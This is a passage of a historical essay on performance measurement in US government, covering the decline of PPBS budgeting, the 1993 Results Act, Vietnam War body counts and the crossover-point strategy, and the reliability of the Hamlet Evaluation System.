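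GAO treats this mismatch, and the separation from Congress that it reflected, as a main cause of failure. The Bureau's own bulletins are good evidence that the mismatch was a nuisance. But needing a crosswalk cannot explain the failure by itself, because the Pentagon needed one too. McNamara made decisions by program and his staff translated them afterward, whereas the civilian agencies often had no program decisions to translate. The Bureau found that many of the memoranda lacked any analysis of major alternatives, so it sharply reduced the number of issues it asked agencies to cover. It also limited the multi-year plans, which had been open to any proposal regardless of cost, to activities already in the budget. This made the plans more realistic, but they added less to what the budget already showed.

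### Who did the work

According to Havens, the new analysts often excluded the people who already ran the budget process, and hinted that budget staff were not competent to do policy analysis and should "stick to counting beans." Those staff felt threatened, and excluding them deprived the analysts of most of the knowledge of how the government actually allocated money. An experienced examiner knows, for example, which programs a subcommittee will protect, and a cabinet secretary has little use for a study that ignores this. Havens thought the exclusion partly explained why PPBS struck people as unrealistic. He was a budget official himself and may have been generous to his colleagues, but he also defended the analysts' basic idea, which makes his criticism easier to believe.

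The agencies were also short of analysts. In the first two years they created almost 900 positions for PPBS and filled nearly 400 of them with new hires. That was an average of about 40 positions for each of the 22 agencies that had to comply, while the Pentagon alone had several hundred analysts. By the fourth year, more than 4,500 civilian employees had attended PPBS training sessions, but the sessions were not enough to turn them into economists.

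In *Program Analysis Revisited*, David Novick (1971) of RAND, an early advocate of program budgeting, reviewed the experience of organizations that had tried to build analytical staffs. He called recruiting and training analysts the largest single problem. He also observed that managers do not ask for analytical studies unless they are in a crisis. If that is right, more analysts would have solved only part of the problem, because someone also had to want their studies.

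Adopting the system everywhere at once made these problems worse. GAO contrasts the few months that civilian agencies had with the more than ten years spent developing the Pentagon's system. Those ten years presumably include RAND's work in the 1950s, since Hitch reached the Pentagon only in 1961. The comparison is still fair, because the civilian agencies had no comparable body of research on schools or job training to draw on. A former agency official charged that the government had imposed PPBS indiscriminately on agencies that could not carry it out, and that the Bureau lacked the competence to guide them. A trial in two or three agencies might have revealed the trouble with crosswalks before two dozen agencies had built program structures that needed them.

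### What Congress could not see

Agencies did not tell Congress which alternatives they had considered, or even why they had chosen a particular course, though Congress often asked. At a congressional hearing, the Bureau argued that the working papers behind the budget were the executive branch's own business, but it conceded that the final requests should draw on the evaluations and cost estimates in the analysis. This position has some logic, because a president who publishes the options he rejected makes it easier for anyone who preferred one of them to argue against his choice.

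Members of Congress replied that they were at a disadvantage in judging the budget, particularly because the results depended so heavily on assumptions. One such assumption was the interest rate used to compare present costs with future benefits. A benefit worth $1,000 in thirty years is worth about $412 today at a rate of 3 percent, and about $57 at 10 percent, so the same dam or training program can pass easily at one rate and fail badly at the other. Someone who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell whether a project was chosen for its merits or because of the interest rate used. Congressional hearings eventually led to a recommendation that agencies use standard rates.

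Congress went back to its usual sources of information, and the agencies soon resumed supplying them. The Pentagon's system lasted even though the Pentagon had also kept its analyses from Congress. McNamara ran a single department and could use the analyses in his own decisions whether or not Congress saw them. By contrast, officials running civilian programs whose money went through states and cities had more people to persuade.

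### Wildavsky and Schick on the cause of death

PPBS still had supporters near the end. William Gorham, who had run the planning office at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, told a congressional subcommittee in June 1970 that the system was "absolutely right in concept" and needed patience and more support. In 1971 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), as the Bureau was by then called, changed its budget instructions so that agencies no longer had to submit the plans, memoranda, studies and crosswalks. According to GAO, the end of PPBS drew remarkably little comment.

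Aaron Wildavsky, who had already complained about the influence of economists on politics, thought PPBS had been impossible from the start. Part of the argument was about who should decide. He wrote in 1961 that the crucial matter in budgeting is whose preferences prevail in disputes over who gets what, a remark that *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (1994) uses as its epigraph. In *PPBS* (1967), he distinguished "pure" efficiency, meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost, from "mixed" efficiency, in which the analyst alters the objective to suit the money available.

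Suppose an analyst finds that Upward Bound could send more students to college by admitting those who are already close to qualifying. The poorest and least prepared applicants would lose their places, but the cost per additional college student would fall. It is a political question whether the program exists to produce as many college students as possible or to help the children with the worst prospects, and the choice of measure settles it without anyone having to argue for the answer.

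Wildavsky also argued, in a 1978 article quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), that program budgeting requires people to relate causes to consequences in all important areas of policy, which no person or organization can do. He added that the system makes mistakes harder to correct. An agency can cut a budget line for personnel or maintenance without giving up any of its objectives. But when money is tied to an objective, officials cannot easily abandon the objective without also abandoning the organization that depends on that money.

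The point about knowledge is strong because the word "all" leaves room for a good study of one program and rules out only a system that needs good studies of everything by the following spring. Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of Ppbs*, similarly argued that the system as a whole failed for exactly the reasons its early critics had given, while its productive parts did not need the framework. The point about correcting mistakes is weaker. Wildavsky wanted errors to be both visible and reversible, but a budget line for personnel makes spending easy to reverse while hiding what the money was supposed to achieve. McKean had objected to the old defense budget for that reason.

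Allen Schick, a political scientist who studied budgeting, put more of the blame on how the government carried out PPBS. In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), he listed the haste, the newcomers' arrogance toward budget traditions and the people who upheld them, the lack of support from leaders, the shortage of analysts and data, and a design that ignored Congress. Above all, Schick argued, PPBS never became part of the routines agencies used to prepare and justify their budgets. The analysts worked alongside that process and had little influence on the resulting budgets.

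Schick's account implies that analysis might have worked once it became part of the budget routine, while Wildavsky's implies that it would have failed anyway. President Carter's zero-base budgeting, introduced in 1977, comes close to testing which of them was right. Agencies had to prepare "decision packages" describing what each activity would achieve at several levels of spending, normally including one below the current level, and then rank them. This time the new procedure replaced the old one inside the executive branch, and the regular managers and budget staff carried it out. All the agencies submitted their paperwork on time, and OMB received about 10,000 packages in the first year.

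Carter's zero-base budgeting seems to have led to few significant budget decisions. One study cited by GAO found that fewer than half of the decision packages it examined contained figures on accomplishments, workload or unit costs. Many agencies set their lower spending level at an arbitrary percentage, usually between 75 and 90 percent of current funding, instead of working out what the program could do with less. This was an imperfect test, because Carter also gave agencies only a few months and did not change what Congress received. But the results suggest that Schick's remedy would not have been enough without the knowledge that Wildavsky said was missing.

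### Havens's reply

Havens thought that reports of PPBS's death were exaggerated, because people used the name for both an administrative process and an analytical concept. The process consisted of the Bureau's bulletins, plans and crosswalks. The concept was the search for a fully rational way to decide how much public money to spend on what. Havens accepted most of the criticism of the process and agreed that it had ended, but he argued that the concept had moved into ordinary budgeting. Budget staff at OMB and in the agencies had learned that it was useful to ask for explicit costs, benefits, tradeoffs and effects in later years, and they kept asking after they stopped calling it PPBS.

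He found the same ideas in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which gave Congress a single structure for deciding on total spending, called for projections five years ahead, and provided for special studies of the decisions that Congress faced. In the 1960s Congress had objected that the executive branch kept its analysis to itself, and now it was acquiring its own. In *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, an essay posted online in 2023, Edward Banfield counts four analytic bodies that Congress set up between 1970 and 1974, including the Congressional Budget Office and a program evaluation division at GAO. Banfield thought this growth was a mistake, so he had no reason to exaggerate it to flatter the analysts.

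This is good evidence that analysis survived, but weaker evidence that PPBS was responsible. Congress was also fighting President Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had appropriated, and that fight alone gave it a motive to build a budget office. The number of analysts also doesn't show that decisions improved. The main evidence for that is the word of Havens, who by 1977 was running GAO's Program Analysis Division. GAO's review twenty years later gives some independent support, crediting PPBS with better information about what agencies did and a lasting increase in the amount and quality of program evaluation.

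Havens also rejected the charge that the planners had wanted to replace politics with calculation. He wrote that hardly anyone responsible for PPBS believed this, and he called the idea of Lyndon Johnson accepting limits from technicians and computers "mind-boggling." In his view, Johnson wanted more information, and the decisions would remain political. GAO disagrees somewhat, describing the system as resting on a presumption that systematic analysis could substitute for political judgment. Havens's account of how such reforms spread partly explains the difference. Sponsors have to oversell reforms to win acceptance, and people later judge the reforms by the sales pitch, which in this case was Johnson's announcement in August 1965.

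In practice, officials used the numbers only as information, and many didn't use them at all. This may be why accounts of PPBS contain little evidence of Goodhart's law. GAO and Havens describe missing data, late reports and too much paperwork, but not agencies inflating their results. Agencies had little reason to falsify figures when their budgets did not depend on them.

### The Results Act of 1993

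In 1993 Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA), which again tried to connect spending with results, this time by statute. The Act addressed several of the earlier complaints. Agencies had to consult Congress on their strategic plans. They had to plan and measure performance using the program activities already listed in the budget, though they could combine or divide them. The Act gave priority to measures of outcomes, such as whether students did better, but allowed activity counts and written descriptions where measuring outcomes wasn't feasible. It also gave agencies seven years, with pilot projects, to do what PPBS had attempted in a few months.

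When GAO interviewed officials about the new law in 1996 and 1997, some of the old disagreements remained. Agency officials wanted to change the program activities to fit their goals, and congressional staff wanted to keep the categories they used to control spending. Shrinking budgets had also created a newer worry. Congressional staff hoped to use performance information to decide which programs to end, and they expected agencies to respond by repackaging the information to obscure poor performance.

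The Act also called for at least five agencies to test budgets that showed what different amounts of money would achieve. OMB postponed these tests by at least a year because very few agencies could yet calculate how a change in funding would change their results.

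## Body counts and the attrition strategy in Vietnam

The American command in Vietnam collected numbers that could advance or ruin an officer's career. The best known was the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported after a fight.

In Normandy in 1944, American commanders could follow the campaign by the ground their troops had taken, as the historian and Army officer Gregory Daddis (2009) describes in *No Sure Victory*. In Vietnam, the United States was defending the Saigon government against the regular army of North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, southern insurgents under communist leadership. South Vietnam had no front line, so ground taken was a poorer guide to progress. American troops could clear a valley, leave it, and find the enemy back there a month later.

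The historian Edwin Moïse points out in *The War in Numbers* that the military never got permission to launch large invasions of Laos or North Vietnam, so it put much of its hope in attrition, which meant killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. In February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, goals for the year. They wanted more people living in secure areas, more territory closed to the Viet Cong, and enemy losses that matched the enemy's ability to field new men. Westmoreland thought the attrition goal had to come first.

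Westmoreland was trying to raise enemy losses above the rate the enemy could sustain, so the Pentagon needed to estimate both the actual and the sustainable rate. *In Retrospect*, by McNamara and VanDemark, gives this as the reason for the body count.

### The crossover point

The crossover point is the moment when enemy losses begin to exceed replacements. Let *S* be the enemy's strength, *L* his losses per week and *R* the number of people he can replace per week. Once *L* is greater than *R*, and if nothing else changes, he runs out of people after

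*T* = *S* / (*L* − *R*) weeks.

On April 27, 1967, Westmoreland told President Johnson that in March the enemy seemed to have begun losing troops faster than it added them. The Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records that he put enemy strength at 285,000. His claim left out the two northernmost provinces, although the threat near the border with North Vietnam was a main reason for wanting more troops. He thought the war could last five years with the 470,000 Americans already approved, three with 565,000, and two with 665,000. Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't add divisions too, and if so, "where does it all end?"

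Enthoven's analysts were already checking the arithmetic behind the attrition strategy. Westmoreland's headquarters and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 people a week indefinitely. The analysts projected weekly enemy losses for three sizes of American force, once at the unusually high rate of early 1967 and once at the average rate for 1966. They assumed that losses would rise in proportion to allied strength, which favored Westmoreland's case.

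| American force | Weekly enemy losses at the early 1967 rate | Weekly enemy losses at the 1966 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already approved (about 483,000) | 3,188 | 2,121 |
| Westmoreland's minimum request (about 559,000) | 3,404 | 2,265 |
| Westmoreland's preferred force (about 676,000) | 3,696 | 2,460 |

Only two of the six projections exceed 3,265. The most favorable leaves a margin of 431 a week, and 285,000 divided by 431 is 661 weeks, or almost 13 years. The approved force would not reach the crossover point at either rate, though Westmoreland believed most of the country had already passed it.

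The margin is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either can change it greatly. The next table starts from the most favorable projection and changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate changed | Weekly margin | Years until the enemy runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 13 |
| Losses 10% higher | 801 | 7 |
| Losses 10% lower | 61 | 89 |
| Losses 12% lower | −13 | Never |
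| Replacements 10% higher | 105 | 52 |
| Replacements 15% higher | −59 | Never |
| Strength 10% higher | 431 | 14 |

A 12 percent error in the losses makes the difference between a long war and an endless one, while an error of the same size in the enemy's strength adds only about a year and a half to the war.

American planners hoped that the leaders in Hanoi would see their army shrinking and give up before it was destroyed, perhaps quite early. Success therefore depended mainly on how many deaths those leaders would accept, a number that does not appear in the formula. As with the damage needed to deter Moscow, no one could measure it in advance.

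### From the battlefield to Washington

Officers on the spot reported bodies by radio, and each headquarters above them passed on a total until the figures reached Saigon. Westmoreland's staff then added losses that nobody had counted. According to Moïse, they assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 had later died of wounds or were permanently disabled. By 1967 they were adding 35. The increase alone raised the losses calculated from a given count by more than 5 percent, nearly half the error needed to erase the crossover in the best case above.

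Almost everyone along this route gained from a high count. Askonas (2017) explains in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months. They could not win a district's loyalty in that time, but they could go out and look for fights, so the body count was the one result they could reliably show the superior who evaluated them. For Westmoreland's headquarters, a high count was evidence that the strategy was working, and for the administration it was good news to give a doubtful public.

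Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, led a battalion in Vietnam. In an interview quoted by Moïse, he recalled that when he told callers on the radio he didn't know his body count, they told him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them. Junior officers gave similar accounts in the Army's 1970 Study on Military Professionalism. According to *Vietnam War body count controversy*, they described being given quotas and ordered to go out and recount until they had enough.

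Judging units by numbers also changed what they did, even when nobody lied. Moïse writes that in 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from the waters where they were more likely to find the enemy. When the measure was body counts, such behavior could get people killed. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on "a body-counting mission."

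### How wrong the counts were

That general was answering a survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist. In 1974 Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Frank Jones of the Army War College reports that 64 percent, or about 111, completed the survey. Of these, 61 percent said body counts were "often inflated."

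Kinnard also asked about the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each allied death, and 55 percent called it a misleading measure of progress. According to the Pentagon Papers, the ratio had risen from 3.3 to 4.2 in late 1966. South Vietnamese deaths fell in that period, but deaths among American and other foreign allied troops doubled, so the improvement would have been hard to recognize in the United States.

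The answers are credible because the generals were criticizing a system that they had run and had often benefited from. One wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their commands. Still, more than a third of the generals did not reply, those who did knew by then how badly the war was going, and the answer "often inflated" leaves the size of the exaggeration unknown. Not every commander went along with the system. HistoryNet quotes General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, as saying that he didn't know his division's count and didn't much care.

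Captured weapons provide a rough check on body counts, because a unit has to produce them. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division under Major General Julian Ewell, who was enthusiastic about body counts, reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, or one for about every 15 reported dead. Even if the division recovered just one weapon for every four armed men it killed, the 748 weapons would account for only about 3,000 dead, leaving almost 8,000 to explain. Some may have been unarmed porters or political workers, and some may never have existed. Others were probably civilians, since an officer who needs a high count has every reason to treat each body as an enemy soldier. The ratio doesn't show how many belong in each group, but under any of these explanations 10,899 is a poor measure of enemy fighters killed.

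Askonas reports that the operation infuriated the officials in charge of pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under secure government control, because it had undone years of their work. Ewell received a promotion and a higher command.

Despite all this, the totals may not have been far too high. Moïse argues that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where Americans or South Vietnamese could count them. Bombs and shells killed people in places that nobody inspected, disease killed others, and units carried away their dead. The deaths that the Americans missed may therefore have balanced the ones they invented. Askonas also thinks the totals were fairly accurate, within 15 or 20 percent, but he argues that this was because artillery and bombing produced the largest share of the count and officers assessed those deaths more cautiously. The two explanations are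 hard to reconcile, since Moïse says it was seldom practical to count bodies in bombarded areas.

An error of 15 or 20 percent, though it would be acceptable for most purposes in a war, was too large for finding the crossover point, which a 12 percent error could erase. Even if the false and missed deaths balanced over the whole war, they might not have balanced in a particular month or division, so a general comparing two of his units could easily have rewarded the worse one.

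### The dispute over whom to count

Estimates of enemy strength came from the order of battle, an intelligence listing of enemy units and personnel. In January 1966 its four main categories were regular combat troops (79,600), support troops (16,911), irregulars (103,573) and political workers (39,175). The irregulars ranged from full-time guerrillas to part-time village militia.

Moïse considers the figure for regular troops fairly reliable, though too low, but says the figures for political workers and irregulars hardly deserved to be called guesses. The listing showed exactly 39,175 political workers every month until October 1967. In May 1966 the intelligence staff raised the number of irregulars to 112,760, and after that it froze too. Together, these two figures made up more than half of the 285,000 that Westmoreland gave Johnson.

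By May 1967 Westmoreland's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, had better estimates of enemy strength, which roughly doubled the count of political workers and raised that of guerrillas and militia by more than 50 percent. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. At a series of conferences that summer, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) argued for a total well over 400,000, while the official figure, which reporters already had, was 297,000. McChristian's successor, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would accept no total above the figure the press was using.

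Westmoreland and his deputy, General Creighton Abrams, suggested leaving the militia out of the total. A commander comparing armies might reasonably ignore a farmer who stands guard two nights a week, because he will not attack an American base. But the farmer can plant a mine, and if American soldiers killed him, he presumably went into the body count. Leaving militia members out of *S* while including them in *L* would make the enemy force appear to shrink faster than it did. One reason the generals gave was that they expected the press to react very badly to a higher total.

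In October the order of battle no longer included the militia or the political workers. The total fell from 295,840 to 235,852, even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops rose considerably.

The pressure soon affected the figures for regular troops too. At the end of January 1968, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. The official listing at the time showed 55,744 soldiers in North Vietnamese units in the South. A month later the intelligence staff quietly raised the January figure to 77,800, and by July they had raised it to 93,501. Moïse thinks that if the staff had acknowledged the buildup in January, people might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously. In *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, Travis (1990) argues more generally that the published figures became less accurate as political pressure on the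 policymakers grew.

The dispute resurfaced in 1982, when a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland of deliberately understating enemy strength. He sued for $120 million. McNamara and VanDemark reject the charge that Westmoreland lied to the president and McNamara, but they accept the CIA's larger argument. CIA analysts had written in May 1967 that the enemy could probably maintain its overall strength for another year, and McNamara came to believe they were right.

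### The analysts' objection

The crossover formula treats *L* as something American commanders could raise by sending more troops, but Enthoven's analysts thought the enemy largely chose it. They made this case in a monthly report, and their office sent about 350 copies of each issue to officials in Washington, Saigon and elsewhere. Thayer (1975) reprints every article in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*.

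In May 1967, the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office sorted 56 firefights from 1966 by how each began. In 37 of them, the enemy attacked or ambushed the Americans. In 7 more, American units ran into a hidden and alert enemy. The American commander knew roughly what he was facing in only 3 fights, and Americans ambushed a moving enemy in only 5. The other 4 were chance meetings.

The sample of 56 fights was small and included only those that someone had written up in detail, so the analysts also read the official reports on 77 operations, which listed 9,458 enemy killed or captured. They could classify only 38 percent of these casualties from the reports. Leaving aside deaths from artillery, mines and the like, 62 percent of the classifiable casualties came from fights that the enemy had sought. The gaps in the reports weaken this result. They also raise doubts about the body count, since officers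 had claimed thousands of casualties without a usable account of how they happened. The best support for the analysts' result came from the Army's own study of other battles, which found that the enemy started 88 percent of them.

Enthoven drew the conclusion for McNamara in a May 1 memorandum, which the Pentagon Papers reproduces. Between the first and last quarters of 1966, American forces had grown by 23 percent but enemy losses by only 13 percent. Enthoven thought the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did, far below the 3,265 it could replace. He saw the war as a race to build a South Vietnamese state that could stand by itself before the American public withdrew its support. The enemy's best strategy was to keep its losses low enough to fight indefinitely, but high enough to tempt Washington into sending more troops until the public rejected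 the war.

A follow-up in September 1968 used monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. The number of enemy attacks accounted for 84 percent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relationship with either. The number of days that allied battalions spent on operations accounted for only 39 percent of the variation in enemy deaths.

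The Army Staff replied that the two sides' activities were not comparable. An enemy attack was a single fight, while an allied operation counted once whether it led to one fight or a dozen. The staff also argued that a side does not have the initiative if it uses its freedom mainly to avoid battle.

The first objection is a good one, and there are others. The period includes the Tet Offensive, when attacks and deaths rose sharply together, and a few such months can produce a high correlation. In II Corps, the military region that included the Central Highlands, enemy attacks had almost no relationship with American deaths. The evidence from individual firefights is therefore stronger than the correlations. The Army's second objection matters less here, because the enemy could defeat a strategy of attrition without dominating the battlefield, as long as its forces were able to leave it.

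The Tet Offensive provided evidence both for and against attrition. The communists took very heavy casualties in the first half of 1968, and Moïse says that this seriously weakened them, so attrition could work for a time. But it worked because they had decided to attack, and about 400 Americans died each week for 21 weeks.

In 1967, Enthoven wanted no more troops and Westmoreland wanted up to 200,000 more. Johnson chose a compromise, which the Pentagon Papers describes as "slightly more of the same."

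### The "McNamara fallacy"

In the popular account, McNamara and his analysts lost the war because they trusted numbers and ignored everything else. This error is called the McNamara fallacy. Writers usually credit the term to the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich, who described the fallacy in the early 1970s as a series of four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Then they ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary value. Next they assume that what they can't easily measure isn't important, and finally that it doesn't exist.

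McNamara replied that some things, such as honor and beauty, cannot be quantified, but that "things you can count, you ought to count," including deaths in a war of attrition. This is reasonable, but it only partly answers his critics. They worried about the enemy's willingness to go on and the villagers' loyalty to Saigon, which mattered more to the outcome than the number of dead and were much harder to measure.

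The fallacy describes some of what happened very well. An official total included the frozen figure for political workers, an arbitrary value, as if it were real, and many officers in the field acted as if only the count mattered. But the fallacy is a poor description of Enthoven's office, where analysts used the military's own figures to argue that more killing would not win the war. They also made public opinion and South Vietnamese nationalism central to their case, though they had no numbers for either. RAND, where systems analysis began, concluded from its research on insurgencies that counts of enemy killed were less relevant in such wars and might even mislead. McNamara was openly questioning the strategy by 1967, according to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*.

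Daddis rejects the popular account for another reason. The Army tried to measure much more than body counts, including pacification and the training of South Vietnamese forces. Askonas, who relies on Daddis's later book, puts the number of measures at more than 180, and HistoryNet's review of that book, *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, mentions 14,000 pounds of reports a day. In this view, the Army lacked a strategy clear enough to show which measures mattered and what a change in them meant.

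In late 1966, large enemy attacks fell to less than half their number in the previous six months, while small ones almost tripled. This was success for an officer who wanted to break up the enemy's big units, but it may well have been failure for one who wanted villagers to be safe at night. More accurate figures could not have settled their disagreement, which was about what the Army was there to do.

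On one day of Operation Attleboro, in the fall of 1966, the Americans reported 170 enemy casualties for one of their own killed and 23 wounded. A senior commander found the operation's results extremely satisfying. But much of the Viet Cong's power in the area came from its political organization in the villages, which the Americans had largely bypassed as they searched for enemy units. The HistoryNet review describes this as Daddis's distinction between effectiveness and progress, since an army can win battles without extending the government's control.

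Daddis's explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the popular one, but it understates one problem with the numbers. A clearer strategy would have helped Westmoreland decide which reports to read first, but it would not have made officers report honestly as long as they were also being judged by those reports. Askonas recognizes this and also argues that managing by metrics and fighting by attrition share a logic of pushing good numbers up and bad ones down. Enthoven's memorandum is a strong counterexample to that argument, because he used numbers to examine whether the United States could control the enemy's losses at all, a question that Westmoreland had left out of his request for troops.

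## The Hamlet Evaluation System: scoring control of the countryside

To judge pacification, officials needed to know how many South Vietnamese lived under their own government's protection, but before 1967 they had poor information about this. A joint American and South Vietnamese reporting system, in use since 1964, judged areas almost entirely by military criteria. Cooper, Corson and colleagues (1972), in *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam*, quote an American official who watched South Vietnam's army move a regiment from district to district, staying a few weeks in each. Enemy incidents fell in each district while the regiment was there, so the maps showed the district as more secure, but incidents soared again when the regiment left.

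In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to design something better. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* reports that he admired a paper system the Marines used near the border with North Vietnam, but wanted one that covered every hamlet and that a computer could process. Hamlets were the smallest settlements with their own officials, about five to a village, and South Vietnam had more than 11,000 of them.

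Under the first draft of the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), the American adviser in each district would have answered 191 yes-or-no questions about each hamlet. A typical district had about 50 hamlets, which meant some 9,500 answers. The American agencies in Saigon thought this unmanageable, so the designers cut the form to 18 ratings and 14 questions about particular problems. The HES began in January 1967, three months after McNamara's request.

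### From eighteen ratings to a national percentage

The district adviser was usually an Army officer who worked alongside the South Vietnamese district chief. Each month he used 18 indicators to rate every hamlet in which the government had at least some control. Nine concerned security, meaning the enemy's military activity, its political organization, and the local defenses. The other nine concerned development, which covered local government, health, education, welfare, and the economy.

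The form defined each grade from A to E. For military incidents, E meant that armed Viet Cong units were in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day. C meant long-range fire at night and occasional sniping on the roads, and A meant a month without incidents in or near the village. A hamlet under Viet Cong control received the label "VC" instead of ratings.

The forms went to the province headquarters for review and then to Saigon, where the staff entered them into a computer. It counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and averaged all 18 ratings with equal weight:

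*H* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₈) / 18.

An average of at least 4.5 made an A hamlet, 3.5 a B, 2.5 a C and 1.5 a D. Anything lower was an E. The American command's own guide, which the US National Archives reproduces in NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, gives the ratings of a sample hamlet, and the arithmetic works out like this:

| Indicators | Ratings | Points | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
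| Nine for security | 3 A, 4 B, 2 C | 15 + 16 + 6 = 37 | 4.11 | B |
| Nine for development | 2 C, 4 D, 3 E | 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 | 1.89 | D |
| All eighteen | | 54 | 3.00 | C |

The command called A, B and C hamlets "relatively secure" and D and E hamlets "contested." The percentage of South Vietnamese who lived in relatively secure hamlets, calculated by adding up the hamlets' populations, became the program's headline figure.

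If the two rows are exchanged, a hamlet with a D for security and a B for development also scores 3.00. Its people also count as relatively secure, even though the guide describes a D hamlet as one where the Viet Cong are active at night and collect taxes. In principle, a hamlet could have the worst possible rating on all nine security indicators and still reach a C by earning nine B's for development. The command's monthly reports included separate averages for security and development, so a careful reader could tell such hamlets apart, but not from the overall grade. Cooper and colleagues report that high development scores occasionally masked a critical security problem, and that many C hamlets were not really secure.

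Another difficulty was that the cutoffs let a small change in a hamlet's score affect the national total more than a large one. A hamlet of 3,000 people with 44 points was contested. If the adviser raised its education rating by one letter, it reached 45 points and the national total of relatively secure people rose by 3,000. An improvement from 46 points to 60 left the total unchanged.

### The 1967 field test

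The Army Concept Team in Vietnam, an evaluation unit, hired the Simulmatics Corporation to find out whether the advisers' ratings could be trusted. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the work, and fieldwork began in August 1967. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) tested reliability, meaning whether other observers would give similar ratings. It did not test construct validity, meaning how well the ratings measured pacification, because nobody had an independent standard for it.

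Teams of officers and civilian analysts interviewed the advisers in 40 districts. The districts were chosen to cover a range of terrain and security levels, not to represent the whole country. In 28 of them, students from Saigon separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The analysts converted the answers into ratings on the same scale as the advisers' ratings and compared the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets agreed perfectly on how the hamlets compared, and 0 would mean no relationship.

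| Source of the comparison ratings | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | Too little information | Too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts, using both sets of interviews | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues judged the system "basically sound" for tracking the country as a whole and areas down to the district level. They considered it reasonably reliable for security trends, but not yet good enough to assess particular indicators in a single hamlet.

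This reading was generous, because the advisers' overall ratings were within one letter grade of the residents' in 68.9 percent of hamlets, compared with the 66.8 percent that the researchers calculated would occur by chance.

Part of the disagreement must have come from the interviews, which were unreliable too. If the analysts' ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the true state of the hamlets, and their errors were unrelated to the advisers' errors, the advisers' security ratings would have a respectable correlation with the truth of about 0.76 (0.53 / 0.7). For development, the same correction raises the correlation only from 0.14 to 0.20.

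However, the errors were probably related. Three-quarters of the advisers named the district chief as a source, and almost half named village and hamlet chiefs. An adviser could therefore agree with a hamlet chief because he had relied on what the chief told him. On the other hand, the interviewers could not safely visit any E or VC hamlets. Leaving out the worst hamlets usually lowers a correlation, so the advisers may have been better at telling safe hamlets from dangerous ones than the table suggests.

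The results for some items were very poor. For example, advisers had to report misconduct by friendly forces that damaged relations with the villagers, and their answers correlated slightly negatively with those of the residents, the chiefs and the analysts. A government trying to win people's loyalty needed this information more than almost anything else on the form.

### The advisers and the form

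Many advisers had too many hamlets to know them well. Pool and colleagues compared each adviser's average rating for his district with the analysts' average. Nine out of ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets agreed with the analysts to within one letter grade, but only two out of five with 80 or more did. The average adviser spent 12.3 hours a month compiling his information and filling in the report, or about 15 minutes per hamlet in a district of 50.

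Danger also kept American advisers away from hamlets. Of the 11 advisers who considered security in their districts low, seven visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who considered it high. The advisers therefore had the least direct knowledge of the places where the outcome was most in doubt.

More than half of the 40 advisers had no training in Vietnamese. Of the 16 in the comparison who knew some, 14 agreed with the analysts. Of the 12 who knew none, only six agreed, and the other six all gave higher ratings. These groups are small, and other differences between the officers may explain part of the gap. But an adviser who could not talk to villagers had to rely on what officials and interpreters told him when he filled in the letter ratings on the form. Belcher describes the advisers as "embodied sensors" for the computer.

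Twenty-eight of the 40 advisers had difficulty fitting what they saw to the form's definitions. Some rated hamlets E for medical services even though a good government clinic was an easy ride away, because the worksheet mentioned only visiting medical teams. The separate guidelines allowed credit for a clinic, but they were long and few advisers reread them each month. Advisers also had to record how confident they were in their ratings, which might have conveyed some of their doubts to Saigon, but 27 of them thought this part had little or no value.

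Pressure to show progress is harder to judge. Only one adviser told the researchers that he considered how his superior would receive his ratings. Two mentioned pressure from their South Vietnamese counterparts, and both said they had resisted it. Officers at the province headquarters denied using the scores to evaluate advisers. Pool and colleagues concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings.

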